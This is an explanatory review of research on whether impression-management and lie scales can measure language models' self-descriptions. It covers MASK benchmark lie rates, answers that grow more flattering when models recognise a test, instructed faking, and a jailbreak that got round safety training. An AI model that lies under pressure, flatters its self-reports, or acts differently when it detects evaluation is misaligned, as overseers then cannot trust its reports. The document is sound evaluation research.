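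Pressure to look good seems to change what such scales measure as well as how high people score. In two studies, researchers wrote new scales for boasting about one's abilities and boasting about one's morals, then compared the scores with independent signs of sincere self-flattery and deliberate impression management. When people answered honestly, both scales correlated mostly with sincere self-flattery. When people had to look good, both correlated more with deliberate impression management. This complicates the view that high scores reflect virtue, even without pressure, because people who answer in good faith may still think a little too well of themselves.

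### How much a high score can tell

The human evidence supports the view that impression management scores partly reflect a real trait, most strongly when people have little to gain from a flattering answer. If Anna scores 12 out of 20 in an anonymous survey, she is somewhat more likely than a low scorer to be honest when nobody can check. Some of her score may come from a rosy view of herself or a tendency to choose 7 on the response scale. Her score barely predicts whether she would share her money.

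The same 12 is less informative in a job application. Going by the Czech figures, an applicant who scores 96 might have scored 96 in an anonymous test too, or might have scored 71 there and raised her answers to get the job.

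## What language models score, and whether the items apply to them

Psychologists can interpret Anna's 12 because they have tested thousands of people and checked some of the answers against friends' reports and dice rolls. No comparable work exists for language models. A few researchers have given models an impression management scale, usually as a small part of a longer set of tests, and most of them asked the model to answer as if it were human.

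### The scores so far

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave Paulhus's questionnaire, the BIDR, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in four sittings between 1 June and 10 July 2023. GPT-3.5 tended to remind users that it was an AI without feelings or opinions, so she first asked it to pretend that it was not an AI model. Compared with the average for men, it scored high on impression management and low on self-deceptive enhancement. Speed suggests that the high score may come from OpenAI's efforts to keep the model safe.

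The scores varied between sittings. On 9 June, GPT-3.5's impression management score was not particularly high, but the model endorsed four of the eight items on the lie scale of a self-esteem questionnaire. A person who endorses three is supposed to retake that questionnaire more honestly. On 10 July, GPT-3.5 endorsed only three, but its impression management score reached its peak. The two scales therefore gave conflicting results about when GPT-3.5 presented itself most favorably.

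It is also unclear whom these scores describe. When Speed asked GPT-3.5 how it was answering, the model sometimes replied that it had made up a persona with positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would. If these replies were accurate, GPT-3.5 was not describing itself in either case.

Speed also tested Samson, a chatbot built on a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards. Samson scored 0 on impression management and very high on narcissism and psychopathy. This is weak evidence that the safeguards produce the saintly answers, because Samson was only one chatbot and couldn't answer Speed's logic problems sensibly, so it may not have answered the questionnaire sensibly either. The 0 is also less extreme than it looks. Twenty answers between 1 and 7 can't add up to less than 20, so Speed presumably used Paulhus's rule of counting only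 the 6s and 7s. Under that rule Ben, who leaned mildly towards virtue on every item, also scored 0.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, used a related questionnaire, the Bidimensional Impression Management Index. Half of its 20 items measure agentic management, which means exaggerating one's competence and status. The other half measure communal management, which means exaggerating one's cooperativeness and playing down bad conduct. The communal items are closer to the BIDR's impression management scale. They told each model to pretend to be human and gave it the questionnaire twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and added six models in June 2024 for a revised version of the paper.

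| Respondent | Agentic (1 to 7) | Communal (1 to 7) | Agreement between the two sittings, communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering honestly | 3.41 | 3.50 | |
| GPT-3 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.60 | .74 |
| GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.80 | .78 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 4.40 | .79 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 3.25 | .67 |
| Llama 3 | 4.60 | 5.25 | .99 |
| Mixtral | 3.70 | 4.10 | .10 |

An agreement of 1 means the model gave the same answers both times, and an agreement near 0 means its answers on one day barely help predict its answers on the other. Bodroža and colleagues treat a score as notable if it is more than one standard deviation from the human average. The human standard deviations are 0.86 (agentic) and 1.06 (communal). Three of the fourteen scores, GPT-4o's agentic score and both of Llama 3's, are notably high. If the fourteen scores came from ordinary people, about two would be that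 high by chance.

So most of these models look like ordinary people, whereas Speed's GPT-3.5 looked unusually virtuous. Even GPT-3.5, in a different version and on a different scale, was barely above the human average for communal management. Bodroža and colleagues infer from the ordinary communal scores that the models have no strong bias towards flattering answers, and hence that their high scores on traits such as agreeableness can be taken as true. This inference is weak, because a model that has to imitate a human might score like an average human just by imitating one well. Evidence from humans also suggests that the scales are poor at separating flattering answers from virtue.

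Bodroža and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which nearly all the models, including GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, scored higher than people on a social desirability scale. When the researchers used a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety training, GPT-4 gave less socially desirable answers, closer to those of the human sample. This is consistent with Samson's 0.

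Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, asked 20 models about themselves instead of about a pretend human. They used the Marlowe-Crowne scale, but dropped 17 of its 33 statements because these describe emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to a model. They used the scale only to test whether answers change when the prompt says they will be made public, so they report no totals for the other 16. A total would be hard to interpret anyway, because Crowne and Marlowe's student average covers all 33 statements and a fair comparison would need the students' results on the same 16.

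*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores. The study used a short version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire, whose lie scale has six yes-or-no items, such as "Do you always practice what you preach?" Each of five models received 826 completed questionnaires, wrote a description of a person who might have given each set of answers, and then answered the questionnaire again as that person. On the lie scale, the personas from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3.1 averaged between 5.90 and 5.94 out of 6, and those from a much smaller Llama 3.2 averaged 5.22.

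We can learn little about the five models from these averages, because the personas mostly reproduced the answers used to create them. The completed questionnaires already averaged 5.89, and some of the descriptions repeat the items almost word for word. GPT-4o produced the original answers while simulating students of about 19. It gave the virtuous answer about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 42 per cent for Crowne and Marlowe's real students. The gap is large but only suggestive, because the two scales have different items.

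None of these studies tested a model released after 2024, and nobody appears to have published a full BIDR score for a model answering as itself.

### Sorting the items

Malberg and colleagues had to discard half of the Marlowe-Crowne scale, and the BIDR would not do much better. Here is a rough sorting of its 20 impression management statements by whether they apply to a model that answers as itself.

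| Kind of item | What the statements are about | What a truthful answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by having no body or childhood (7) | Speeding, littering, keeping extra change, stealing when young, false sick leave, damaging library books, declaring goods at customs | Nothing about the model's character |
| Conduct that conversations can show (7) | Lying, covering up mistakes, swearing, gossiping, speaking ill of a friend, taking advantage of someone, getting even | How the model behaves |
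| Confessions of a private failing (2) | Having awful habits, doing things one doesn't tell others about | Unclear |
| Hard to place (4) | Listening in on private talk, reading sexy books, taking other people's things, obeying laws when nobody would notice | The definitions, and what the model has access to |

Some placements are debatable. A model can claim to declare everything at customs only in the empty sense that it never goes through customs. A truthful model might even lose a point on the statement about sexy books, since its training text almost certainly included some.

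The seven items in the top row are enough to produce a high score. Suppose a model truthfully gives the most virtuous answer to all seven, and answers the other thirteen exactly like the average student in Uziel and Schmidt-Barad's study, at 4.37. Its average is

(7 × 7 + 13 × 4.37) / 20 = 5.29

The students' standard deviation was 0.86, so the model scores more than one standard deviation above their mean. By Bodroža and colleagues' standard, its score would be notably high, although it has neither lied nor behaved better than a student.

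Asking the model to pretend to be human replaces this problem with another, because the model must then invent the behavior it reports, such as whether it speeds when driving. Bodroža and colleagues suspect that inventing answers this way made some models' responses unstable. Several models changed their answers considerably between sittings on the HEXACO questionnaire, which asks about specific everyday experiences such as cleaning one's home. Their answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which asks for more general self-descriptions, were mostly steadier.

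The conduct items are more promising, because a researcher can compare the answers with transcripts. For example, when Speed gave GPT-3.5 a logic problem about three playing cards, it insisted after repeated questioning that none of them was a queen, although the problem mentioned one. If a model often does this and also denies ever covering up its mistakes, the denial looks doubtful, but it could still be true if the model didn't notice its mistakes.

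The word "never" is also a problem here. Anna's "I never swear" covers one life, but a model holds many conversations at once. If it swears unprompted in one conversation in 100,000 and has ten million conversations a day, it swears 100 times a day, though almost no user would see it do so. Its "never" is false if the respondent is the model as a whole, but true if the respondent is only the new conversation in which someone asks, because it hasn't done anything there yet. A rate therefore makes more sense for a model than "never".

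The items that ask for a confession are the hardest to score. A person who firmly denies "I have some pretty awful habits" earns a point, because everyone is assumed to have a few. It is unclear what a model's awful habits would be, or whether its denial would be modest, vain or just accurate. Confessions are also easy to elicit. When Speed asked GPT-3.5 to adopt a persona with negative traits, it reported very low self-esteem. An admission of awful habits might likewise reflect only the persona the prompt suggested. More generally, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, interpret models' questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts, not as evidence of human-like dispositions.

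### When the virtue is not improbable

Even a well-chosen item, such as the one about swearing, raises suspicion only if few respondents have the virtue. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let p be the share of respondents who really never swear. Let h be the chance that one of them claims so, and f the chance that a respondent who does swear makes the same claim. Then

chance that a claim is true = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

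The figures below are invented, with h at 90 per cent throughout.

| Share who really never swear (p) | Chance that a claim is true, if 10% of the others make it falsely | Chance that a claim is true, if 90% of the others make it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

In the top row, at the 10 per cent rate of false claims, about two-thirds of the people who claim never to swear are wrong or lying, much as the designers of lie scales assumed. Trained assistants are probably nearer the bottom row, where the same claim is almost certainly true at the same rate of false claims. Someone who applies the human base rate to a model will therefore suspect it of lying when its answer accurately reflects its training.

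It would be just as wrong to take the claim as reassurance. In the right-hand column, respondents who swear are as likely to claim that they don't as respondents who never swear, so the chance that the claim is true is still p. A trained self-description would produce this pattern.

Nobody knows p for models, and it is hard to say what population it would describe. Only a few assistants are widely used, and their developers train them in broadly similar ways, so they are nothing like a random sample of possible respondents. A researcher could estimate how often one particular model swears by counting in its transcripts, but that would make asking the model unnecessary.

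The value of p also differs from item to item. Most assistants may well avoid swearing and gossip, but GPT-3.5's behaviour over the missing queen suggests that fewer readily admit mistakes. An assistant's claim that it avoids swearing is therefore probably true, and its claim that it admits mistakes is quite possibly false, but each adds one point to the same total.

Adding up many items is supposed to strengthen the case for suspicion. If 30 per cent of people have each of five virtues, and the virtues are unrelated, only about one person in 400 has all five. Real virtues tend to go together, so the true figure is higher, but a person who claims all five still looks suspicious. If 95 per cent of assistants have each virtue, about 77 per cent have all five, even if the virtues are unrelated. Training a model to be polite and honest is also likely to instil several of them at once. A high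 total is therefore roughly what one would expect from a truthful assistant.

### Saying yes to everything, and running out of room

Some models' scores may also come from a habit of agreeing. On 12 June 2023, Speed gave GPT-3.5 the MMPI-2, a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements, and it answered "true" to 77 per cent of them. It scored 120 on the test's scale for this tendency, where a score above 80 normally invalidates the results. It also got the lowest possible score on the test's Lie scale. Speed reports that in people a low score goes with a relaxed, unrighteous outlook. However, points on the Lie scale come only from answering "false" to statements that admit small faults, so a respondent who answers "true" to nearly everything will score low whatever their outlook.

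The BIDR guards against this by having equal numbers of virtue claims and admitted faults, so agreeing with everything should raise the score on one half as much as it lowers it on the other. This works only if the answers have room to move. Suppose a model would score 6 on every item after reversing, but a habit of agreeing raises each raw answer by 2. Each virtue claim then gains only 1 point, because the scale ends at 7, while each fault item loses the full 2.

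| Respondent | Ten virtue claims | Ten faults, before and after reversing | Sum (20 to 140) | Paulhus's count (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit of agreeing | 6 | 2, then 6 | 120 | 20 |
| Adds 2 to every answer where it can | 7 | 4, then 4 | 110 | 10 |
| Answers 7 to everything | 7 | 7, then 1 | 80 | 10 |

A mild habit of agreeing lowers this model's sum by 10 points and halves its count. The respondent in the bottom row contradicts itself throughout, claiming every virtue and admitting every fault, but its count of 10 is not far below Anna's 12, and its sum of 80 is close to the 87 that corresponds to the average student. A single total can't distinguish it from someone with a moderate view of herself, but separate averages for the two halves would show the contradiction.

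This could affect how to interpret GPT-3.5's BIDR score, especially if Speed counted the extreme answers. But the self-deceptive enhancement scale also mixes the two kinds of item, so a habit of agreeing should push both scores towards the same point. GPT-3.5 scored high on one and low on the other, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain the scores.

Scores close to the maximum cause a different problem, which is clearest in Amidei and colleagues' lie scale. Personas that average 5.94 out of 6 barely differ from one another, so a few unusual ones can determine the statistics. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items agree and has a maximum of 1, was .97 for the larger Llama model and .02 for the small one. The .97 may come from about eight of the 826 personas. If those eight gave the unvirtuous answer to all six items and everyone else gave the virtuous answer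 to all six, the average would be 5.94 and alpha would be close to 1.

Amidei and colleagues also rewrote the input answers to make the personas score as high as possible on psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, but left the lie-scale answers unchanged. One would expect an aggressive, antisocial person not to always practise what they preach. Yet the lie-scale average fell only from 5.90 to 5.42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by less than a quarter of a point for each of the other models. These personas were copying their input, so this isn't a fair test of how a model would describe itself. Still, if even antisocial personas score near the maximum, the scale has almost no room to show an increase if the test situation gives a model more reason to look good.

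## Experiments that change the test situation

Researchers have used other questionnaires to test whether a model flatters itself more when it has a reason to. They ask the model the same questions in two situations and compare the answers. A model that accurately reports a stable disposition should answer much the same way in both, whereas one that is faking should give more flattering answers when someone who matters will see them.

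Researchers can compare the answers people give in an anonymous survey with those they give when applying for a job. Language models don't apply for jobs, so most of the experiments change something else, such as how obvious it is that the questions come from a test.

### One question at a time, or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) reported the first result of this kind in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, in batches of 1 to 20 questions. Each batch had a new session, so a model given one question could not see the other 99. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on batch size.

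| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

People generally see the first four traits as good and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, as bad, so every score moved in the flattering direction. Salecha and colleagues reported an average rise of about 0.75 points on the four desirable traits (the scores in the table give 0.81), or 1.22 human standard deviations. A rise that large would move an average person to about the 89th percentile.

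The larger batches may have mattered because they made the test easier to recognise. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more flattering even when it saw a single question, by about as much as if it had seen five at once. This is the study's best evidence that the perceived situation matters, because only the description of the task changed.

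Newer models mostly shifted more. Between one question and ten, the average shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but only 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Opus, the larger Claude 3 model, shifted by 0.62, and Haiku, the smaller one, by 0.29. Haiku therefore shifted less than GPT-3.5, although Claude 3 recognised the survey about twice as often (assuming that the figure for Claude 3 covers both versions). Recognising a test is probably not enough by itself to make a model's answers flattering.

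A tendency to agree that grew with batch size could produce a similar pattern. To test this, Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 one version of the questionnaire with every item positively worded and another with every item reversed. Scores shifted by 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. Agreement should shift scores in opposite directions on the two versions, while a bias towards desirable answers should shift both the same way. If the two effects simply add up, agreement can't explain the average of the two shifts, about 0.57 points. This estimate is rough because adding negations to an item may change more than its direction. Paraphrasing the items made little difference to the shift, so GPT-4 was probably not just reciting memorised answers.

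### What single questions measure

*Beyond BFI* (2025) found that the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o shifted substantially when only the number of questions per prompt changed. *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires* (O'Malley, 2026) repeats the original design more closely. O'Malley gave four OpenAI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini) questionnaires on depression, anxiety, drinking and lifestyle. Each model completed 100 trials seeing one item at a time and 100 seeing the whole questionnaire. The models consistently gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire, with average depression and anxiety scores up to 11.9 points, or 1.3 human standard deviations, lower.

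O'Malley concludes that models under-report stigmatised symptoms when they detect evaluation. But a score that fell by 11.9 points must have started at 11.9 or higher. Clinicians commonly treat 10 as the threshold for moderate symptoms on both the depression and the anxiety questionnaire, so at least one model's answers suggested at least moderate depression or anxiety when it saw the items singly. It is hard to see what those symptoms could describe in a chatbot. It has not slept badly for the past two weeks, for example, so the healthy answer is, if anything, more accurate.

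GPT-4's answers to single personality questions raise a similar doubt. They average between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3, which could mean that GPT-4 was describing an average character or that it was hardly describing a character at all. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined this kind of answer in 56 models. They presented every question in a fresh session and used a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. This allowed them to split each model's answers into two parts:

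trait = midpoint + ½ × (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items)

bias = ½ × (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) − midpoint

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Trait estimates for the models clustered near the midpoint. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. The most capable models were less biased, but still more biased than the average person.

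If we can learn so little about a model's character from single questions, we can't assume that GPT-4 was candid when it saw one question and flattering when it saw twenty. Its answers may instead have gone from nearly uninformative to definite. This doubt has limits, because variation between models doesn't measure how favourably they all describe themselves on average, and GPT-4's agreeableness was noticeably above the midpoint even when it saw one question at a time.

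Nobody appears to have repeated the batch experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the models described themselves as caring, self-controlled and uninterested in dominating others, and their answers were similar across five repetitions. Repeating a test under the same conditions can't show whether the audience matters, but the researchers also changed the situation by giving every questionnaire in both Chinese and English.

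When tested in Chinese rather than English, the models tended to score lower on agreeableness and emotional stability, which is less flattering, but also lower on moral disengagement (a readiness to excuse harmful acts), which is more flattering. A model's self-description can evidently change for reasons other than making the model look good. Some of the change may come from which items the models answered, since they gave no valid answer to 17 per cent of items in English and 9 per cent in Chinese.

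### Telling a model to fake

Okada and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing baseline by assigning the model a personality. They created 50 personas, each with a Big Five profile, and had nine models from 2025 answer as each persona. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give a really good impression.

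For each trait, the researchers calculated

shift = score when told to impress − score when told to be honest

d = average shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

The sign for neuroticism was reversed, so a positive d always means a more flattering profile. The scores came from item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate a respondent's level on a trait from the whole pattern of answers.

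A large d means that the shift was consistent, not necessarily large. Suppose four personas' agreeableness scores rise by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so that the average shift is 0.5 and d is about 6.1. If the scores had changed by −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the average would still be 0.5, but d would be about 0.6. The d values here therefore can't be compared with those of Salecha and colleagues, who divided by the variation between people rather than the variation in shifts.

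When the models rated statements one by one from 1 to 7, their scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs and asked the models which statement in each pair fitted the persona better, and by how much. The paired statements described different traits but were about equally desirable, so a respondent who wanted to look good had little reason to prefer either. For example, "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas" were both rated 8.75 out of 9 for desirability. With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

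The paired version still recovered the personas' assigned profiles reasonably well, though usually less well than the ratings did. It also produced half as many answers, which probably made the scores noisier. Noisier scores would increase the standard deviation of the shifts and reduce d, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer answers.

The strength of this design is that each persona's profile is fixed in advance, so an answer that departs from it to make a good impression is known to be false for that persona. But the researchers asked for the false answers, as in the human experiments with instructed fakers, so a model that complies isn't deceiving them. The study shows that the models can fake, but not whether they do so without being told.

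The success of the matched pairs doesn't settle that either. Pairing makes it hard for a model to claim every virtue at once, whether it is trying to impress an audience or just has a trained habit of describing itself as good.

### Comparing a statement with a belief

To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to get this evidence. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to be believed. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

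The procedure first gives a model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a statement for someone who would benefit. It then asks the model about the claim three times without the pressure, and adds two related questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. Another language model extracts the position each answer takes, and a program compares them. If the answers to the neutral questions are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief on the matter and do not count a lie. Otherwise, an answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, but not if it is evasive.

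Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. To check the benchmark's verdicts on GPT-4o, the researchers asked it a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, in effect whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of the benchmark on 12 models and reported high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A high score here means few lies, so a model that evaded every question would score 100 per cent.

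The same comparison could be made for an impression management item. A researcher would ask a model several times, in varied and neutral wording, whether it ever covers up its mistakes, and then ask again when it seems to have something to gain from saying it never does. The neutral condition is hard to create because any question about the model's own conduct may put pressure on it to look good, unlike a question about the poverty rate. The consistency checks would not help, because a model thoroughly trained to give a flattering self-description would repeat it every time.

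A model also may not take the pressure in a test seriously. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a MASK example in which the model plays a Secret Service agent and the President asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model treats the prompt as fiction, its false statements may not be lies, just as an actor's lines on stage aren't.

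A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If a new prompt has changed a model's belief, an answer that contradicts an earlier one is weaker evidence of lying.

### From a shift to a charge of faking

Suppose Anna gives herself 4 out of 7 on "I never swear" when a friend asks casually, and 7 when an employer asks. If her flatmate has often heard her swear, the 7 looks like faking. If her flatmate has never heard her swear, the 4 was probably careless or overly modest, and the 7 is more accurate. The change from 4 to 7 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether she was faking.

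A shift in answers shows that they are sensitive to context. It is faking only if the less flattering answer matches the respondent's belief or behaviour and the audience caused the change. Salecha and colleagues compared two sets of GPT-4's answers with each other but not with its behaviour in conversation, so the model may well be as agreeable as its score of 4.41 suggests.

A rival explanation for the shift doesn't involve an audience. A single statement with a request for a number gives little indication of who should be answering. Twenty statements about personality look more like an interview with a particular character, and the character the model plays most readily is the polite assistant of post-training. As the number of items grows, they evoke the assistant more strongly, and the model's answers become more like the assistant's. Telling the model that it is taking a personality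 test could have the same effect.

Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the study's researchers, gives a similar account. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he suggested that the questions activate earlier training, so the models behave in ways that training has reinforced. He added that nobody had trained them to answer personality surveys this way. Earlier text can steer a model even without an audience. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it.

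Research on prejudice offers some indirect support for the rival account. Social scientists often ask people to judge descriptions of invented individuals, which hides the purpose of the study and makes people less guarded. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested four sets of such descriptions on about 500 people each and on eleven models. People felt less close to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models showed the reverse, for example by rating people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland. Favourable answers about minorities were strongest in post-trained models, but negative biases persisted in less explicit tests.

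If the models were faking for an audience, hiding the purpose of the test should have made their answers less guarded. It doesn't seem to have done so, which fits better with a trained reaction to any mention of a minority. However, the descriptions state religion and nationality explicitly, so the models may still have detected the test's purpose.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish a learned reaction from an attempt to influence what someone believes. Their example is a dog that whines at the door, as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A dog trying to fool its owner would change its approach. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing only what its audience knows or wants. The table shows what each account predicts.

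| Change to the test | If the model is faking | If the items evoke the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions, with good reason to think nobody will evaluate the answers | Less flattering | About the same |
| One personality question after nineteen ordinary requests for help | About the same as one question alone | More flattering |
| Twenty questions, for a reader who treats saintly answers as a sign of lying | Less flattering | About the same |

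Under the third change, a respondent who understands how lie scales work can look good only by admitting some faults. The change would need careful wording, because a model could take a remark about suspicious readers as an instruction to admit more faults. None of these changes would reveal which answers are true. To find that out, researchers also need to observe the model's behaviour under the same conditions in which it answers the questions, because that behaviour may change with the audience too.

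## What training changes: comparisons before and after

In the batch experiments, a series of personality questions may simply have brought out the polite manner that the models learned in post-training, which would explain their flattering answers. Researchers can check this by asking a model the same questions before and after post-training. They can also train a model to behave in one particular way and see whether its answers about itself change too.

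### Three routes to a higher score

Suppose a model rates "I never swear" at 4 before post-training and 7 afterwards. Its developers could have raised the rating in at least three ways.

The example replies used in training may have changed the model's conduct. If they stay polite whatever the user types, the model stops swearing, and its answer to a question about swearing changes because its habits have. This explanation requires a link between what a model does and how it describes itself, and it isn't obvious that one exists. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so it can't recall its past behavior the way a person can.

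Training may have changed how a model describes itself. Users ask assistants what they are like, and the example replies to such questions are presumably modest and virtuous, so a model can learn them as stock replies.

Training may instead have produced a character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the Persona Selection Model, a proposal by Marks and colleagues. On this view, a model first learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training then selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. The model would infer whatever the training examples left out from the rest of the character, so its conduct and self-description would both come from that character. Kocielnik and colleagues call this kind of link common-cause coupling, and distinguish it from a model matching its behaviour to questionnaire answers that are still in the conversation.

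*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that the result could be a patchwork. Such a model might describe itself as one speaker would but act as another would.

| What training shaped | Effect of training conduct alone | Effect of training self-description alone | How accurate the self-report is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Self-report follows, even when it is unflattering | Little change in conduct | Good for the trained habit, unknown elsewhere |
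| Self-description | Self-report stays the same | Self-report improves, conduct doesn't | No better for this model than for any other assistant |
| One character | Both change, even in areas the examples never covered | Both change | Good while the model stays in character |

Developers normally train a model's behavior and self-description together, so comparing a finished assistant with its base model can show whether the answers change but can't separate the three routes.

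### Six models before and after

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of six small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Both versions of each model completed questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, meaning control over one's own behaviour in pursuit of goals. Each version answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings.

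They then used logistic regression to see which traits distinguish post-trained models from base models. The regression gives each trait a coefficient, β. If a set of answers scores one standard deviation higher on a trait and the same on the others, the odds that it came from a post-trained model are multiplied by e^β.

| Trait | β | Odds multiplied by | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 4.4 | Yes |
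| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 2.1 | Yes (p = .041) |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.9 | No |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.5 | No |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.3 | Yes |

Post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues put the differences at about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, 0.5 for agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism. These figures are probably loose, because β measures how well a trait separates the two groups, not the distance between their averages. The agreeableness result is the weakest of the three, with a 95 per cent interval for β from 0.03 to 1.44. Han and colleagues report that self-regulation also rose, but give no coefficient.

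The post-trained models' answers also varied less, though the paper gives two sets of figures for this. The median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an answer from the middle one, fell by 60 to 66 per cent. The introduction gives smaller falls of 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation, without naming the measure. Both sets can be right if the smaller figures come from a measure that is more sensitive to stray answers, such as the standard deviation. For example, if a base model answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and its post-trained version answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the median absolute deviation falls from 1 to 0, but the standard deviation falls only from about 1.4 to 1.2.

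In a separate test, answers had become significantly steadier on five of the six traits, but not on agreeableness (p = .54).

Several of these changes fit the profile of people who score high on impression management, who tend to be agreeable and emotionally stable. Uziel thinks the scales measure a kind of self-control. But high scorers also tend to be conscientious, and conscientiousness did not rise. Openness, which changed most, is not one of the main traits that correlate with impression management in people. Han and colleagues gave the models no impression management scale and no measure of honesty-humility, so their results give some reason to expect that post-training raises impression management scores but don't show that it does. Salecha and colleagues did not test how such training affects their models' flattering answers and left that to future research.

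Agreeableness alone would not raise impression management scores much. The two correlated only .30 in Uziel and Schmidt-Barad's student sample. If models followed the same pattern, an increase of half a standard deviation in agreeableness would go with an increase of about 0.15 standard deviations in impression management.

It is also unclear whose answers the models gave before post-training. The prompt for the base models ended with "My rating is", and a base model continues such a text as any of many possible writers might. Han and colleagues may therefore have compared many possible writers with a single assistant, and we would expect many writers to give more varied answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models reproduced human responses slightly better than their post-trained versions did, across model families and sizes. According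 to the paper, less random answering probably doesn't explain this, because a model that only became less random would keep the same most likely answer.

The traits were also more closely connected after post-training. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted self-regulation, whereas in post-trained models all five traits did, neuroticism negatively and the others positively. Han and colleagues point out that most of the new links match those found in people. But a general preference for good-sounding answers would also raise every desirable trait together, making the traits look connected. The strongest link was with extraversion, where the human evidence is mixed. This fits a general preference a little better than a human-like personality.

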